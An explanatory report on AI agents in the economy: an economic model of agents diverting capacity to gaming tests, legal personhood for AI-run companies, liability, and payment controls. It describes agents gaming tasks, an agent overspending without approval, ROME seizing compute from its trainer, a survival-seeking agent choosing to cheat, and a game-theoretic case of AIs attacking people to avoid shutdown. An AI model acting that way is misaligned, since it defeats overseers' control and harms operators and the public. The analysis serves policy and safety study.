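In the basic model, people own every firm and receive all wages and profits. Each firm gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values scoring well on a task the owner doesn't want done, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent divides its capacity between the two. The more capacity agents across the economy divert to such tasks, the more likely firms are to suffer a shared loss, such as a disruption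 that spreads between them through systems they have in common.

Prices restrain the agents because useful AI work becomes more valuable when there is less of it. If agents divert more capacity, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit, and an agent loses more profit by diverting it. The penalty in this model is lost profit, not bankruptcy, and it deters an agent only to the extent that the agent values profit.

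The common loss works against this restraint. Agents that expect others to divert a lot also expect a disaster to wipe out much of their firms' profits but leave their own test scores unchanged. Useful work then looks less worthwhile, so they divert more too. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the scores by the same proportion as the profits.

In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. It can also balance at 35%, but small errors in what agents expect would push it away from that level. Under the model's formula, the chance of a common loss is about 14% when agents divert 3% and about 99% when they divert 87%. The agents have the same goals in both cases and differ only in what they expect the others to do.

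Putting many firms under one AI controller could make matters better or worse. When a large controller diverts capacity, it lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper. But a disaster would hit all its firms at once, which gives it a reason to divert less.

Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests. Pinter finds that more checking doesn't always make people better off, because it raises production and wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. But in the basic model, moving a little spending from AI capacity to checks helps, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

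To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their 12 central assessments imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and that no second, worse outcome is possible. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. These are AI models' guesses about AI misbehaviour, so they illustrate Pinter's model but are not evidence about real firms.

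Pinter's model also leaves out agents that own firms. Such an agent could respond to every price, earn a large profit and spend it on things no person wants.

### Would AI make firms smaller?

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, expects AI to disperse economic power. His office's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had criticised the idea of companies run by AI. Milei argues that AI makes it easier to start a business, so firms should become smaller and more numerous, and that legal personhood for AI companies may be an "antidote" to concentration. He is more worried about states because, in his view, only governments have a monopoly of power.

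Agents could plausibly lower the cost of starting a business, because an owner whose agent can find suppliers, set prices and keep accounts doesn't need to hire managers. But more firms wouldn't necessarily mean more owners or more competition. One investor could own a thousand small companies that all depend on the same AI supplier, and the companies' agents could collude on prices.

Ownership of capital is already much less equal than income. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. If income moves from workers to shareholders, it will therefore become more concentrated, even if the average firm shrinks. Growiec and colleagues also expect a few companies to dominate the supply of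 AI, because advanced models cost a lot to train and very little to copy.

Economic change can still overturn old fortunes. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge on England's landowners, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. This gives Milei some support, since today's largest companies may not stay on top. But people who hope that owning some shares will protect their influence could also lose it, as the landowners did.

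Milei also argues that extreme inequality would defeat itself, because a world in which demand can't keep up with supply "will simply grind to a halt". That is true only if people are the only customers. Korinek (2018) argues in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. Agents could buy chips, electricity and repairs from each other, so a lack of human demand might hurt people without stopping production. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of Korinek's work, adds that machines would take a growing share of scarce resources.

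### Designing separate markets for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose deciding in advance how agents may trade. They think agents are on course to join the human economy by accident, with few barriers between the two. They prefer deliberately designed markets that are partly separated from the rest of the economy, so that a crash among agents does less damage outside.

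One option is to give agents a special currency, with some human oversight over exchanges for ordinary money. Each person's agent could start with the same amount. If two agents want the same hotel room, one could let the other have it in return for some of this currency, then spend that on something its user values more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Communities could also set up markets that reward agents for working on a public goal, such as managing a university campus's energy use, starting with small trials.

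Equal budgets wouldn't guarantee equal results, because more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals. People without an agent would also need some other way to take part. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

A separate currency for agents could limit how much rich agents affect everyone else. If agents could convert only a small amount into ordinary money each day, even an enormous balance wouldn't let them buy up a region's farmland. But the tighter that limit, the less reason anyone has to earn the currency, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless.

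No single company or government could create the separation alone, because agents could keep trading wherever sellers accepted ordinary money or stablecoins.

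## Who answers for an agent's spending

An AI agent is not a legal person, so when it runs up a debt or harms somebody, courts look for a person or company that should pay. HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* quotes the historian Harari, who defines legal personhood as the status that lets an entity "own property, open bank accounts, make donations, sign contracts, sue and be sued". Companies have this status. Qu and colleagues point out that courts treat AI as software and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable.

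### Contracts and harms under present law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states completed in 1999, sets rules for contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to take actions or answer messages without a person reviewing them. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it or saw the terms. The Act's official comments treat the program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

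When Andon Market's agent ordered tinned seafood without anyone's approval, the business owed the supplier just as if a manager had placed the order. An operator who removes the approval step gives up the chance to stop a purchase but still has to pay for it.

After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

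The law offers an operator little help when an agent buys the wrong thing. Under the Uniform Act, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the mistake. This protects a customer who mistypes a quantity, but not the owner of a program that gets the quantity wrong. A family whose agent books flights for the wrong weekend would have to rely on the ordinary contract rules on mistakes, which mostly help when the seller knew or should have known about the error.

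It is also hard to say what an agent "knew". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer of the program that profited had known when writing it, found no attempt to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That method works less well for an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes its trading rules in advance. A court might look at the operator's instructions instead, but an instruction such as "make a profit" would show very little about what the operator knew of a particular trade.

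People who never made a contract with the agent can sue for negligence, or argue that the AI was a defective product. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers, without deciding whether they were liable.

### When the operator is unknown, gone or one of many

All of these rules require someone to hold responsible. A victim who knows only a blockchain address may never find out who started the agent. Sometimes the operator is known but has died, or was a company that no longer exists, while the agent goes on spending. If the agent has also copied itself and changed its methods, its behaviour may have little to do with anything the operator chose. Qu and colleagues expect this to make it increasingly hard to trace a harmful act to a particular person in a way a court would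 accept.

Several parties can also share responsibility for the same loss. Suppose an agent sends $20,000 of a customer's money to the wrong account. The operator's instruction was ambiguous, the model misread it, and the wallet software showed no warning. A court can divide the blame among the operator, the model's developer and the wallet company, but the customer may first have to pay lawyers and technical experts more than $20,000 to work out who did what.

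American courts have already dealt with organisations that were supposed to have no owner. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs on smart contracts, and its token holders vote on what it does. Under American law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether they intend to or not. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts.

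In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users sued after a thief tricked one of the project's developers and stole about $55 million. The judge found it plausible that people whose tokens let them vote on the DAO's affairs were partners. If they were, someone with 1% of the tokens could have to pay the suing users' entire loss of about $1.7 million, then try to recover shares of it from the other holders.

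After the same DAO renamed itself Ooki, an American financial regulator sued it as an unincorporated association. The judge let the regulator deliver the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a third judge allowed partnership claims to proceed against three investment firms, including Marc Andreessen's, and dismissed the claims against a fourth.

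None of these rulings followed a full trial, and in the two partnership cases the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. But the rulings suggest that courts won't simply accept a claim that nobody is in charge. People who vote on how an agent invests its treasury, and share its profits, could be in the same position as Lido's investors. Partnership law wouldn't cover an agent that one person released without keeping any share, because a partnership needs at least two people.

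### Companies without human members

Putting an agent inside a company gives victims an identifiable entity to sue, but that company may not need any human members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already allow this. The agreement that governs a limited liability company (LLC) can commit it to follow the decisions of a piece of software. If the last human member then left, Bayern reasoned, the software would control a company that could own property and sign contracts.

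The objection is that lawmakers never meant LLCs to work this way. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thinks the company's own agreement could override this rule, but Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubts that courts would allow this. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warns that criminals could use such companies and that states competing for registration fees might be slow to stop them. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

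Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have barred AI from becoming a legal person, in laws that also cover things such as animals or rivers. These bans don't clearly affect Bayern's company, because there the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and would make owners or users responsible for the harm it causes. That would close the legal gap, but it wouldn't help a victim who can't find the owner.

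### Argentina's non-human corporations

RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 Argentina's President Milei announced in the Financial Times a legal category of "non-human corporations". The Nerve quotes him as promising in his article that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", and as calling limited liability a "precondition" for such companies to exist.

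The government's May draft is less radical in places. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines an "automated company" as one that does business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no employees or other human workers for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its founding document and put "Automatizada" in its name, so anyone dealing with it can tell that it is automated. Like other companies, it can do anything lawful if its founding document names no particular purpose.

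But under the draft's first article, a company still needs at least one member who contributes to it. An automated company therefore has an owner, but that owner may be another company, because the draft lets one single-member company own another. The founding document must identify the members.

The automated company pays for harm caused by its AI out of its own assets. Its members normally lose only what they agreed to put in, even if the company leaves taxes or wages unpaid. But a court can hold members or controllers liable if they use the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim doesn't have to prove that they meant harm. The draft also bans hidden members and front men, and makes them liable without limit.

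The version without shareholders is a separate form modelled on DAO. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), drawing on lawyers' analyses, lists three people it still requires:

- a legal representative, who acts for the organisation whenever the law requires a person's signature
- a promoter, who answers without limit for its obligations at formation
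- a compliance officer, wherever rules against money laundering apply

Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO* adds an administrator, who is liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or a breach of the law or of instructions.

These duties do not fully cover ordinary mistakes. Suppose that two years after the organisation was set up, its agent misreads a supplier's description and sells thousands of customers a worthless product. The promoter's liability concerns the organisation's formation, and the representative may have signed nothing related to the sales. If the administrator followed the law and the instructions, the customers may have a claim only against whatever money the organisation has left.

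Lawmakers raised objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs at a Senate hearing in June, Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, replied that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*.

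By August the government had made a concession. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, which rules out a company with no human or legal person behind it. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people, but also said the company's administration should include at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems. If another company can fill that role, the victims may find that it has no money either.

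At that point the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, and no vote had been reported by early December. La Arena's *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a Sesiones Extraordinarias* (2026) reports that the government has called Congress into special session for all of December, with the 2027 budget and electoral reform among the main items. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but includes human responsibility in its title and would identify the real owners.

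### Can bankruptcy do the work of prison?

Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times a few days after the announcement. La Nación (2026) quotes Harari comparing legal personhood to an all-purpose key that would let AI into financial, economic and political systems. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) cites the examples of owning assets, suing people and donating to political campaigns.

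The heart of the dispute is whether anything would deter such a company from breaking the law. Harari's case runs roughly as follows:

1. The threat of prison helps to keep human executives within the law.
2. Nobody can send an AI to prison.
3. Bankruptcy would be like death for an AI that runs a company, so it would do anything to avoid it.
4. Such an AI is therefore likely to behave recklessly.

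In a reply published by the Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, Milei accepts the first three steps for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if bankruptcy is death for an AI, it has more to lose than an executive facing prison, so it should be more careful to obey the law. He adds that people cheated by an AI would be better off with a company whose assets they can claim than with no protection.

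Both arguments are weakest at the third step. Evidence that agents resist being shut down is limited, and an agent may pursue its task without trying to preserve the company. Bankruptcy also doesn't have to end the agent. The same model can run another company the next day, and if the agent has moved its money elsewhere, the bankruptcy may not leave it poorer.

Suppose, though, that an agent does want to keep its company alive above everything else. Companies go bankrupt when they run out of money, whether or not they have broken the law, so cheating can make survival more likely. Say a struggling company has a 20% chance of going bankrupt this year if it trades honestly. Cheating would cut that to 5% but add a separate 5% chance that the authorities catch it and close it down. Its total chance of closing would then be just under 10%, so the agent would cheat. Honesty would be safer only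 if the chance of being caught were above about 16%.

Milei's reasoning works better for a healthy company. If honest trading carries a 1% risk of bankruptcy, and cheating would halve that risk but add the same 5% risk of being caught, then cheating raises the total risk of closure from 1% to about 5.5%. An agent that acts to survive would therefore stay honest. The threat of closure is thus a stronger deterrent when a company has little to gain from cheating.

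Milei also points out that humans cheat, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. But Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about 12 years in custody. When people run a company, prosecutors can still charge someone after the money is gone. Milei promises that an AI company would face the same penalties as any other firm, but he doesn't say which person could be prosecuted.

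The two also disagree about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had offered as a model of how a new kind of company can create wealth. Harari pointed out that it burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. Milei answers that the company could do this because the Dutch state had given it powers to govern territory, make treaties and use military force. Milei has the better argument on this point, since nobody proposes to give an automated company an army. But his reply doesn't address the worry about lawsuits and campaign donations, which are open to ordinary companies.

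The Next Web reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. But a company can be a legal person without anyone believing it thinks or feels, so rejecting AI consciousness doesn't settle whether a company run by AI would be useful or safe.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens liability as a deterrent, because a company that can lose only its assets will ignore any harm that exceeds them.

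Suppose a venture would earn $1 million but has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, five times the gain, so the venture shouldn't go ahead. Now suppose an automated company with $100,000 in assets runs it, and pays the $1 million to its backers before anyone can sue. Its expected payment to victims is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000. That leaves an expected profit of $990,000, so the company goes ahead.

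Keeping the $1 million in the company would help little. The victims could then claim $1.1 million, which raises the expected payment to $110,000, still far below the $1 million gain. With a 10% chance of harm, the company will be deterred only if it stands to lose more than $10 million.

The table compares three remedies: a bond, which is money set aside for possible victims and returned if nothing goes wrong; insurance that covers the whole harm; and making a promoter personally liable for everything the company does.

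| Arrangement | Money available to victims | Expected cost of the risk to the venture | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| The same, with a $1 million bond | $1.1 million | $110,000 | Yes |
| The same, with a $50 million bond | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance at a fair price | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| Promoter with $2 million of their own | $2.1 million | $210,000 | Yes, judging by averages alone |

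A large bond stops the dangerous venture, but it can also stop safe ones. Suppose another venture would earn the same $1 million with only a 0.1% chance of the same harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so the venture is well worth doing. But if tying up $50 million for a year costs 5% in lost interest, the bond costs $2.5 million, which is more than the venture would earn, so it never starts. Shavell made a similar objection to minimum asset requirements in a later paper.

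Insurance can separate the two ventures if the insurer judges the risk well enough, because a fair premium would be $50,000 for the safe one and $5 million for the dangerous one. If the insurer believed the dangerous venture had a 1% chance of causing harm, it would charge $500,000, and the venture would still be profitable. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, since anything above 2% would make the premium too high for the venture to profit. But the insurer may find it hard to distinguish 2% from 10% when an agent has a short record and there are no similar agents to compare it with.

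Liability works differently on a promoter, because people don't judge a risk only by its average outcome. Someone with $2 million and a family home might refuse a 10% chance of losing everything, even for an expected profit. Harari finds this deterrent missing in an AI. However, the people who profit have good reason to choose a promoter with little to lose. At the same 10% risk, someone with $20,000 has an expected loss of only $2,000, which a $5,000 fee for signing the papers more than covers. Argentina's proposed ban on front men is aimed at such arrangements, though the authorities would have to discover them. And if the promoter is liable only for obligations at formation, that liability doesn't cover harm that comes later.

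Humans also run undercapitalised companies, but agents would make the problem larger because starting a company takes an agent little effort. An operator could put each of 100 risky ventures into its own company, so that a disaster in one would leave the profits of the other 99 untouched.

### Property rights as protection for people

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a very different case for legal rights. They argue that people would be safer if advanced AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. Their argument concerns future AIs that have their own goals, which conflict with ours, and are capable of acting on them.

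People could switch such an AI off or retrain it to want something else at any time. An AI that expects this has a reason to act against people first, and people who expect that have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. A table of invented numbers can illustrate this, with people's payoff first in each cell.

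| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each ends up with 1.

Trade gives people and AIs something to lose by attacking each other. Suppose peace alone is worth 3 to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5. Suppose peace also allows years of trade worth another 10 to each side, which ends if either attacks. Staying peaceful is then worth 13, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade on this scale needs contracts and property, because an AI won't work for a payment that people can refuse to make or take back. They think a bare right not to be switched off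 would achieve less, because people would get no continuing benefit from respecting it.

Even in the improved game, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, so peace still depends largely on whether each side trusts the other. An AI might also doubt that its rights will last, because a legislature that grants them can repeal them.

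The rights that reduce an AI's incentive to attack can also increase its power to do so, because an AI that earns and saves for decades becomes more able to win a conflict. If a successful attack became worth 20 to the AI instead of 5, trade would have to be worth more than 17 to keep the peace.

People must also have something that the AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. For example, a surgeon who types fast still hires a typist. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough from it to live on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might still outbid people for land and energy.

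The argument has little force for today's agents. A shop's agent buys stock because its operator told it to, and it has no interests of its own that a contract could protect. Giving it property rights would mainly benefit the operator, who could leave the debts with the agent. It would also be unclear who owed them. If an agent signs a contract and then makes 50 copies of itself, the other party needs to know which copy is liable, or whose money will cover the debt.

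### Seizing the agent's money and pursuing its backers

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give a self-sovereign agent a limited legal identity for practical reasons, as a middle ground between banning personhood and granting full human rights. Courts could then fine the agent, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield people who use an agent to do harm and then blame it.

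They propose attaching obligations to the agent's money, so that a court can freeze or seize it. They would also keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. In the $50 million example, victims could take the company's $100,000 and then pursue the backers who received the $1 million. If the backers had $15 million between them and were liable for all of the harm, their expected payment would be about $1.5 million. That is more than they received, so the venture would no longer be worth starting.

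Liability depends largely on who counts as having materially helped. The person who launched the agent clearly did, and so did an investor who chose its strategy. A cloud company that rented it a server for $20 a month is a harder case. If such suppliers were liable for everything their customers' agents did, many would refuse to serve agents. A reasonable compromise is to link liability to safeguards, so that a supplier would have a defence only if it had checked its customer's identity and responded to complaints.

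Liability for those who profit also has limits. A charity, for example, might accept an anonymous donation without knowing that it came from an agent. It may be fair to make the charity return the money, but not to make it pay for all the harm the agent caused. The rule also does not cover people who never wanted a profit. Qu and colleagues concede that legal risk may not deter such people, some of whom may release agents anonymously. If nobody can identify who released an agent, victims could recover only the money the agent still holds, and only if a court can reach it.

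## Limits that work without a person at every payment

A lawsuit can begin only after an agent has spent the money, but operators, banks and shops can set limits that take effect before a payment, or soon enough afterwards to save what is left. To be reliable, these limits have to run outside the agent, because safeguards inside it sometimes fail. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent had such internal safeguards. It asked users to approve purchases, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post by Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog, mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for the confirmation it was supposed to get. A $20 card limit would have stopped that purchase whatever the agent did.

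### Caps and lists of permitted recipients

A cap per payment limits the cost of one mistake, and a cap per period limits the cost of a series of them. The bank, card issuer or smart contract adds up the agent's payments during the period and declines any that would take the total over the cap. If a $500 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after, so a cap on spending in any 24-hour period is safer.

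Shops can enforce caps too. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced "Agent Profiles", which are separate for each agent and sit inside the customer's account. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) explains that customers will either approve every purchase or set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The agent never receives the card number, and Walmart will block agents that break its rules. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) adds that customers can delete a profile at any time.

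Rijo notes that Walmart has not said whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. A $200 daily limit would let an agent spend $6,000 in 30 days, compared with $200 under a monthly limit.

A list of permitted recipients controls where the money goes. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that the payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards for agents. The issuer creates a virtual card number for a particular use, and FIS wants each card to have a spending limit, a list of merchants and an expiry date.

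A list of approved recipients would have kept Lobstar Wilde from giving its tokens to a stranger, but it would also have blocked the small tips that the agent often sent. Similarly, a shopping agent that may buy from only five shops can't compare 300. The usual compromise is for a person to approve each new recipient once. The list still doesn't help if a fraudster takes over an approved supplier's account, and it does little to limit what an agent buys from a marketplace that sells almost everything.

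### Escalation, delay and split keys

Escalation means that ordinary software sends unusual payments to a person and lets the rest through. Cross describes checks that run before the agent's payment request goes out, so the agent can't use persuasion to get past them. If the software flags 1% of an agent's 200 daily payments, the operator has two to review instead of 200. That should make careful review much more likely, though the studies of approval described earlier did not test payments.

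The weak point is the definition of "unusual". If the software flags any payment more than 50% above the previous month's average, an agent whose typical order grows by 10% a month never triggers it, although its orders more than triple in a year. The operator also has to decide what happens to a flagged payment if nobody answers, because counting silence as consent lets the payment through whenever the operator is asleep.

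With delayed settlement, the bank or smart contract notifies the operator of a payment, holds it for a set period, such as 24 hours, and then sends it unless the operator cancels. In the earlier example, an agent picked up a wrong account number at eight in the evening and made 100 bad payments by morning. With a 24-hour hold, the operator could have canceled all 100 that morning. The hold has to last longer than the gap between the operator's checks, so an operator who checks only on Mondays needs a hold of more than a week. Delayed settlement doesn't work when an agent is buying data it needs in the middle of a task.

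In escrow, a third party holds the payment and releases it when the work passes an agreed check. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for "fee-only" tasks, such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee. Escrow works only as well as the check, so someone has to be able to tell a good report from a bad one.

A smart contract can split control of a wallet among three keys, held for example by the agent, the operator and a lawyer, and require any two of them to sign each payment. The agent then can't spend alone. If its key is lost or it misbehaves, the operator and the lawyer can still move the money. In a wallet with only two keys that must both sign, the money could get stuck.

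But if a person has to sign every time, split keys are still a form of human approval, so they suit a reserve that the agent seldom uses. An operator could instead give the second key to software that signs any payment that meets the rules. This is sensible as long as the software is simple. If it is another language model, it may have the same weaknesses as the agent, as the AI manager Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop.

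### Identifying agents, or blocking them

An agent identifier, which could be a number or a signed certificate, lets a bank or shop know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. For payments, the identifier also needs to be traceable to a person or company that will take responsibility for the agent. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard, Poppy, that personal agents would use to identify themselves and show that they have the customer's permission.

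An identifier lets others refuse a payment or find the operator afterwards, but it doesn't stop a payment by itself. It also covers only the agent that carries it. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can start other agents to do part of a job, and that nobody has a good method for detecting this.

For now, many American banks keep outside agents from moving money. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October 2026 that letting in just any agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks outside agents when it detects them using a customer's login. Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block outside agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Schwab's chief executive gets a daily count of blocked attempts and says there aren't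 many.

Blocking works only if the bank notices that the customer is software. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays a report by Axios, which Reuters could not immediately confirm, that banks find this difficult and that some agents had contacted their call centres. Customers who give an agent their password may have to bear any loss, because the bank can't treat the agent's payments as unauthorised, a person in the industry told Dunya News.

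Instead of banning agents, some banks let them see an account but not pay from it. Hong reports that Scalable Capital in Germany lets customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't withdraw money. Neither arrangement would let an agent pay someone's bills unsupervised. Banks could allow that more safely if they could recognise an agent and set separate limits for it, as Walmart plans to do.

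### Payment systems as points of control

The practices of individual banks and shops could become a deliberate policy. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues that governments should consider the financial system as a way to control agents after their developers have released them. Many current proposals for reducing the risks of AI focus on the advanced chips that developers need to train it. Those chips make a good control point because they are easy to detect and count, and few companies make them. Denton finds the same advantages in payments:

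1. An agent with money can hire people, rent computers and buy advertising, so it can do much more than one without.
2. Most payments pass through a small number of banks and networks, such as Visa and SWIFT.
3. These firms can see and measure payments, and they can refuse them. Laws against money laundering already oblige them to watch for illegal ones.
4. Cutting off an agent's payments would therefore work as a kind of off-switch, even if its program runs on computers in several countries.

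Denton suggests five tools. Authorities could require operators to register wallets agents control, and payment firms could tighten control of the software connections agents use. Rules could limit what these wallets may pay for and how much they may spend. Payment firms could flag unusual activity and pass it to a person, and authorities could prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. The rules would apply only to agents, so people would keep their present freedom over their own money.

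A government can also undo these measures if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, by raising a cap or reopening an account. That is a good reason to start with payments, although reopening an account doesn't undo the harm to a business that missed its rent while the account was frozen.

The fourth step is the weakest. An agent can do damage without making a payment, as ROME did when it took computing power from the company training it. Cryptocurrency also gives agents a way around the banks, because a public blockchain doesn't require anyone to open an account or pass identity checks. Gong explains that regulated finance requires a person to do both, so software can't become a customer on its own.

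Denton replies that most economic activity, including hiring and purchasing, still takes place in the regulated financial system. An agent with cryptocurrency usually has to exchange it for ordinary money at some point, and exchanges can check their customers' identities. Even decentralised networks tend to develop important hubs, such as stablecoin issuers. Sellers are another control point. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power could help oversee agents that no ordinary service provider runs.

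How well control through payments works depends on what the agent wants to buy. An agent that needs 1,000 processors or a lorry-load of goods will almost certainly deal with an identifiable firm, but one that needs only a small server can choose from many sellers, some of which already accept cryptocurrency. Payment controls should therefore limit how large an uncontrolled agent can grow, but they won't prevent small ones from existing.

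Freezing an agent's money is the strongest tool that banks and stablecoin issuers have. A bank suspends the agent's account, while a stablecoin issuer marks the agent's address so that the token's contract rejects any transfer from it. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. The bank or stablecoin issuer must first learn which account or address to freeze.

A freeze is much more useful when combined with a cap. Suppose a bank takes two days to notice that an agent holding $50,000 is faulty. Without a cap, the agent could send all of the money away in the first minute. If it can spend only $500 a day, about $49,000 is left when the bank freezes the account.

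### Bonds, insurance and underwriting

Bonds and insurance pay for losses that the other controls fail to prevent. A bond large enough to cover rare disasters would stop many worthwhile ventures, so most recent proposals involve insurance. The insurer also has a reason to enforce the other limits, for example by charging less for agents that can't pay new recipients without approval.

The market for insuring agents' mistakes is still immature. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues find that most of this insurance is "silent", meaning that it comes from general policies written without agents in mind, and insurers haven't priced the risk. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, which leaves businesses without cover. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones, because the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four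 months. Trout and colleagues recommend basing prices on tests of the agent itself, and think that cover worth billions is possible by 2030. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from a larger market.

Hua and colleagues propose insuring individual jobs through what they call the Agentic Risk Standard. Escrow protects the fee, as described above, but an agent hired to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter would judge the risk, charge a premium and promise to repay the customer if the agent fails. It could also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, money the provider would lose if the agent failed.

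Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent loses the whole $10,000, and the provider puts up $2,000. Each failure then costs the underwriter $8,000, so its average loss is $80 per job. If it charges a premium of $100 per job, it collects $100,000 from 1,000 jobs and can expect about ten failures, costing $80,000.

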